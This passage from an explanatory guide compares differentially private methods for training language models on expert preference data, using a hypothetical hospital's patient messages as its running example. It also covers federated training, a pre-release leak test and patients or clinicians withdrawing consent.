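Applying this to a whole policy can prevent the model from learning nearly anything from the choices. Jiang and colleagues tried it with DPO on a three-billion-parameter model, using the Anthropic conversations. Even with an ε of 16, which allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of almost nine million, the model ranked the preferred answer higher on only 55% of test pairs, compared with 64% without privacy protection. Training also took six times as long because each record's gradient had to be handled separately.

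Cho and Sun avoid much of the problem by freezing the language model inside the reward model and privately training only the scoring layer on top. The gradients for this layer have a natural maximum length, so clipping rarely distorts them. A public model then generates several answers to a new prompt, and the private reward model selects the one it scores highest.

Cho and Sun trained their reward model on 32,000 of Anthropic's pairs and tested it on 8,000 others. It picked the preferred answer 58.9% of the time at an ε of 0.5 and 59.7% at an ε of 2. Two methods that trained the policy privately scored 52–53%. The comparison is probably unfair to those methods, because Cho and Sun scored them by the probability the policy gave each whole answer, without comparing it to the original model's. That probability is lower for long answers than for short ones, however good they are. The paper gives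 no accuracy for the same reward model without privacy, so the accuracy lost to privacy is unknown. Accuracy barely changed with ε, which Cho and Sun take as a sign that the frozen model was the main limit.

Their simulated data give a fairer comparison because the true rewards are known. With 1,000 comparisons and a strong penalty for leaving the starting policy, their method closed 57% of the distance between the starting policy and the best possible one, while both rival methods did worse than the starting policy. But with only 100 comparisons and a weak penalty, private DPO did better than their method. Their theory also suggests that privacy adds the most error in small projects, because doubling the number of pairs halves the ordinary error but cuts the extra error from privacy to a quarter.

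A reward model that picks among finished answers can select a safe one only if at least one of them is safe. In one example, the prompt asked for a businessman's phone number. With two or four answers to choose from, the reward model selected an invented number, and it selected a refusal only when there were eight or more.

### Protecting everything one expert contributed

None of the methods so far hides a clinician's habits. To do that with randomised response, the hospital would have to divide one privacy budget among all her choices. With 250 choices and a total ε of 1, each choice gets 0.004, and the program keeps the real verdict 50.1% of the time, barely more often than chance.

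Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use private gradient training. They average the gradients from each person's choices, so that each person counts once. They then check that most people's averages lie close together, drop those far from the rest, and add noise in proportion to the spread of the remaining averages. People who have made many choices tend to have steadier averages, so the method needs less noise than clipping would.

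In Zhang and colleagues' summarisation test, 1,800 users each contributed 50 choices, and GPT-4 was the judge. At an ε of 3, every private method lost to the model before this training more often than it won. At an ε of 8, their method won 63% of the time with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. The researchers set the number of users and choices per user, so these users may have differed less than real experts do.

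The hospital can't copy this with 12 clinicians, because hiding one of them would mean hiding 8% of the data, rather than the small fraction of a percent that one person contributes among 1,800. The method also relies on people broadly agreeing. If the eight clinicians who want every reply to mention phoning the clinic had very different averages from the four who don't, only 56% of comparisons between clinicians would count as close. The method requires about 80%, so training would probably stop altogether.

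### The four methods compared

| Method | What it protects | What the trainer sees | Largest dataset tested | Cost in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | All of one person's choices | Real choices and all text | 1,800 people with 50 choices each | Worse than the starting model at ε = 3; 63% wins at ε = 8 |
| Wu and colleagues | One choice | Flipped choices and all text | 38,821 pairs | 61% wins at ε = 2, against 70% for ordinary DPO |
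| Cho and Sun | One whole record | Everything | 32,000 pairs | Unknown; picks the preferred answer 59–60% of the time |
| Jiang and colleagues | One choice | Real choices and all text | 161,000 pairs | 1–3 points of accuracy at ε = 1 |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because they used different models and measures and protect different things. PrivDPO loses the least quality partly because it protects the least. Only Cho and Sun's method covers the kind of material the hospital most needs to protect, since its first duty is to Maria. Wu and colleagues' method is the only one that protects experts from the people training the model, which could matter to a freelancer working for a company she doesn't know.

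### When the policy keeps the guarantee

If the hospital trains a reward model privately and then uses it to train a policy, the policy inherits the reward model's privacy guarantee, because further use of a private result does not weaken that guarantee. This holds only if the rest of the training does not use the private data, and the hospital's ordinary process would break that condition in several places.

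The biggest problem is the prompts used in reinforcement learning. The policy needs messages to answer, and the hospital would naturally use the 1,800 it already has. The policy would then train on its own drafts about Maria's knee and her warfarin, which the reward model's guarantee doesn't cover. Invented messages solve this, provided that no person or model wrote them by adapting real ones. Messages from patients who agreed to the release would also work, although the guarantee wouldn't cover those patients.

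The policy can also leak information in smaller ways. A starting model the hospital had already trained on old letters could reveal those letters. Rubric lines based on comments about particular patients carry information that the privacy guarantee does not cover. So do the clinicians' checks, because they use private records to decide which version of the policy to keep. A hospital that wants to state an ε for its released policy has to account for all of these leaks or remove their sources.

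Not training a policy avoids most of this. As in Cho and Sun's experiment, a public model could write 16 drafts for each new message and the private reward model could choose one. That takes more computing time per reply, and the drafts will be no better than the public model can write.

### Keeping the records where they are

Federated training lets several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each organisation trains a copy on its own servers and sends only the changes in the weights to a coordinator, which averages them and sends back the new model.

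Training at each hospital avoids creating one large central database that could be stolen, but it doesn't make the model private. The model changes each hospital sends come from its records, and a coordinator may be able to work out parts of a message from them, especially if the hospital trained on only a few messages that round. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the coordinator see only the total of all the hospitals' changes. The finished model can still repeat or reveal what it learned, so the hospitals would also need clipping and noise.

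The hospital in the example already keeps its records on its own servers, so federated training would add work without protecting anyone else. It becomes worthwhile when hospitals want to draw on more experts. If 150 similar groups took part, they would have 1,800 clinicians, matching the number of users Zhang and colleagues had, and could start to hide one clinician's habits among the rest. The groups would also have to agree on the guidance, or the model would learn a mixture of 150 standards.

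### What the hospital should do

The right choice depends on who can use the model. For use inside the hospital, the group should train as usual on the cleaned messages, keep the reward model and policy on its own servers, and have clinicians approve each reply. Training with formal privacy would lose too much of the signal in its small dataset, and the people who could attack the model are mainly staff, many of whom can already open patient records. The remaining danger is that one patient's details appear in a reply to another. The approving clinician may catch this, and a leak test can check for it.

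If the group wants to give the model to outsiders, it should build a separate version. This version would combine a reward model, trained privately with each patient as one entry, with either invented prompts or a public model's drafts. The group should set ε before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to loosen the privacy limit until the model looks good. With only 2,400 choices, this version may well be no better than the public model it started from, in which case the hospital shouldn't release it. Sharing the 48 rubrics after a privacy check would probably help another hospital more and expose patients less.

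### A leak test before release

The test needs preparation before training starts. The hospital has kept about 200 messages out of the reward model's training, and it should also keep them out of the policy's prompts, so that it has unused messages to compare with used ones. It should also plant 20 invented messages in the training data, each with a made-up detail such as "my locker number is 7312". Staff who didn't train the model then run four checks:

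1. They generate 10,000 replies and search them for names, numbers and unusual phrases that occur in only one patient's messages. They also give the policy the first half of 200 training messages and see whether it completes them.
2. For each planted message, they compare how probable the model finds the real detail and 999 alternatives. Without memorisation, the chance that any of the 20 real details comes first is about 2%.
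3. They mix 200 training messages with the 200 unused ones and try to tell them apart from the model's probabilities. Guessing gets about 200 of the 400 right, give or take 20.
4. They repeat Jiang and colleagues' test on the clinicians' choices. With only 200 unused pairs the margin of error is at least seven points, so the test could miss a leak as large as those found with ordinary DPO.

In the third check, average accuracy can hide the patients most at risk. Suppose the staff get 212 of 400 messages right, which looks like chance, but get 19 of the 20 they were surest of right. Guessing would almost never produce that result, so it means the model has memorised a few unusual messages. These may well belong to patients with rare conditions, who are also the easiest to identify.

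If outsiders will be able to use the reward model, the staff should test it as well. If any check finds a leak, the hospital should remove or rewrite the messages that caused it, train again from the original model, and repeat all four checks with new planted details. Blocking only the leaked phrase would leave the information in the model, where a different question could still draw it out.

A clean result only means that these attacks failed. Someone who knows Maria could ask more precise questions than the staff did, and researchers may find better attacks after the release.

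### When somebody withdraws

If Maria withdraws her consent before training, the hospital deletes her records and nothing else needs to change. If she withdraws it after training, her message has already influenced the reward model and the policy, and perhaps a rubric. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier training unlawful, but the hospital can't keep using her data on the basis of that consent.

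The only sure way to remove her influence is to train again without her records. This fits the hospital's schedule, which already includes a new reward model and a fresh start for the policy before each run. The hospital could, for example, collect withdrawals and retrain every three months, as long as it tells patients about the delay. If a model has been repeating someone's details, the hospital should stop using it at once.

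Researchers have developed unlearning methods for models that are too expensive to retrain. These methods adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. It is hard to prove that they have worked, because a model can stop repeating a fact and still contain it. If the hospital had instead trained its model with differential privacy, treating each patient as one entry and setting ε to 1, Maria's records could have had only a limited effect on the model. That limit might reassure her, but it would not fulfil her request for removal.

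If a clinician withdraws, the hospital loses her 250 choices, about 47 comments and four rubrics. It can retrain the model without her choices, and a colleague can rewrite the rubrics in about six hours. But if she was one of the four clinicians who wanted fewer instructions to phone the clinic, the model will move towards the majority's view. The hospital plans to destroy the list linking codes to names after the last appeal, and then it won't be able to tell which verdicts were hers. Before clinicians start, it should tell them that the deadline for withdrawing is the date it destroys the list.

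Retraining doesn't help once outsiders have downloaded a model, because nobody can make them delete the old copy. The hospital could run the model on its own servers and let outsiders send it messages. It could then replace the model after a withdrawal and limit how many questions each user asks, which would slow most of these attacks. To use the model, though, the other hospitals would have to send it their own patients' messages, and their rules may forbid that too.
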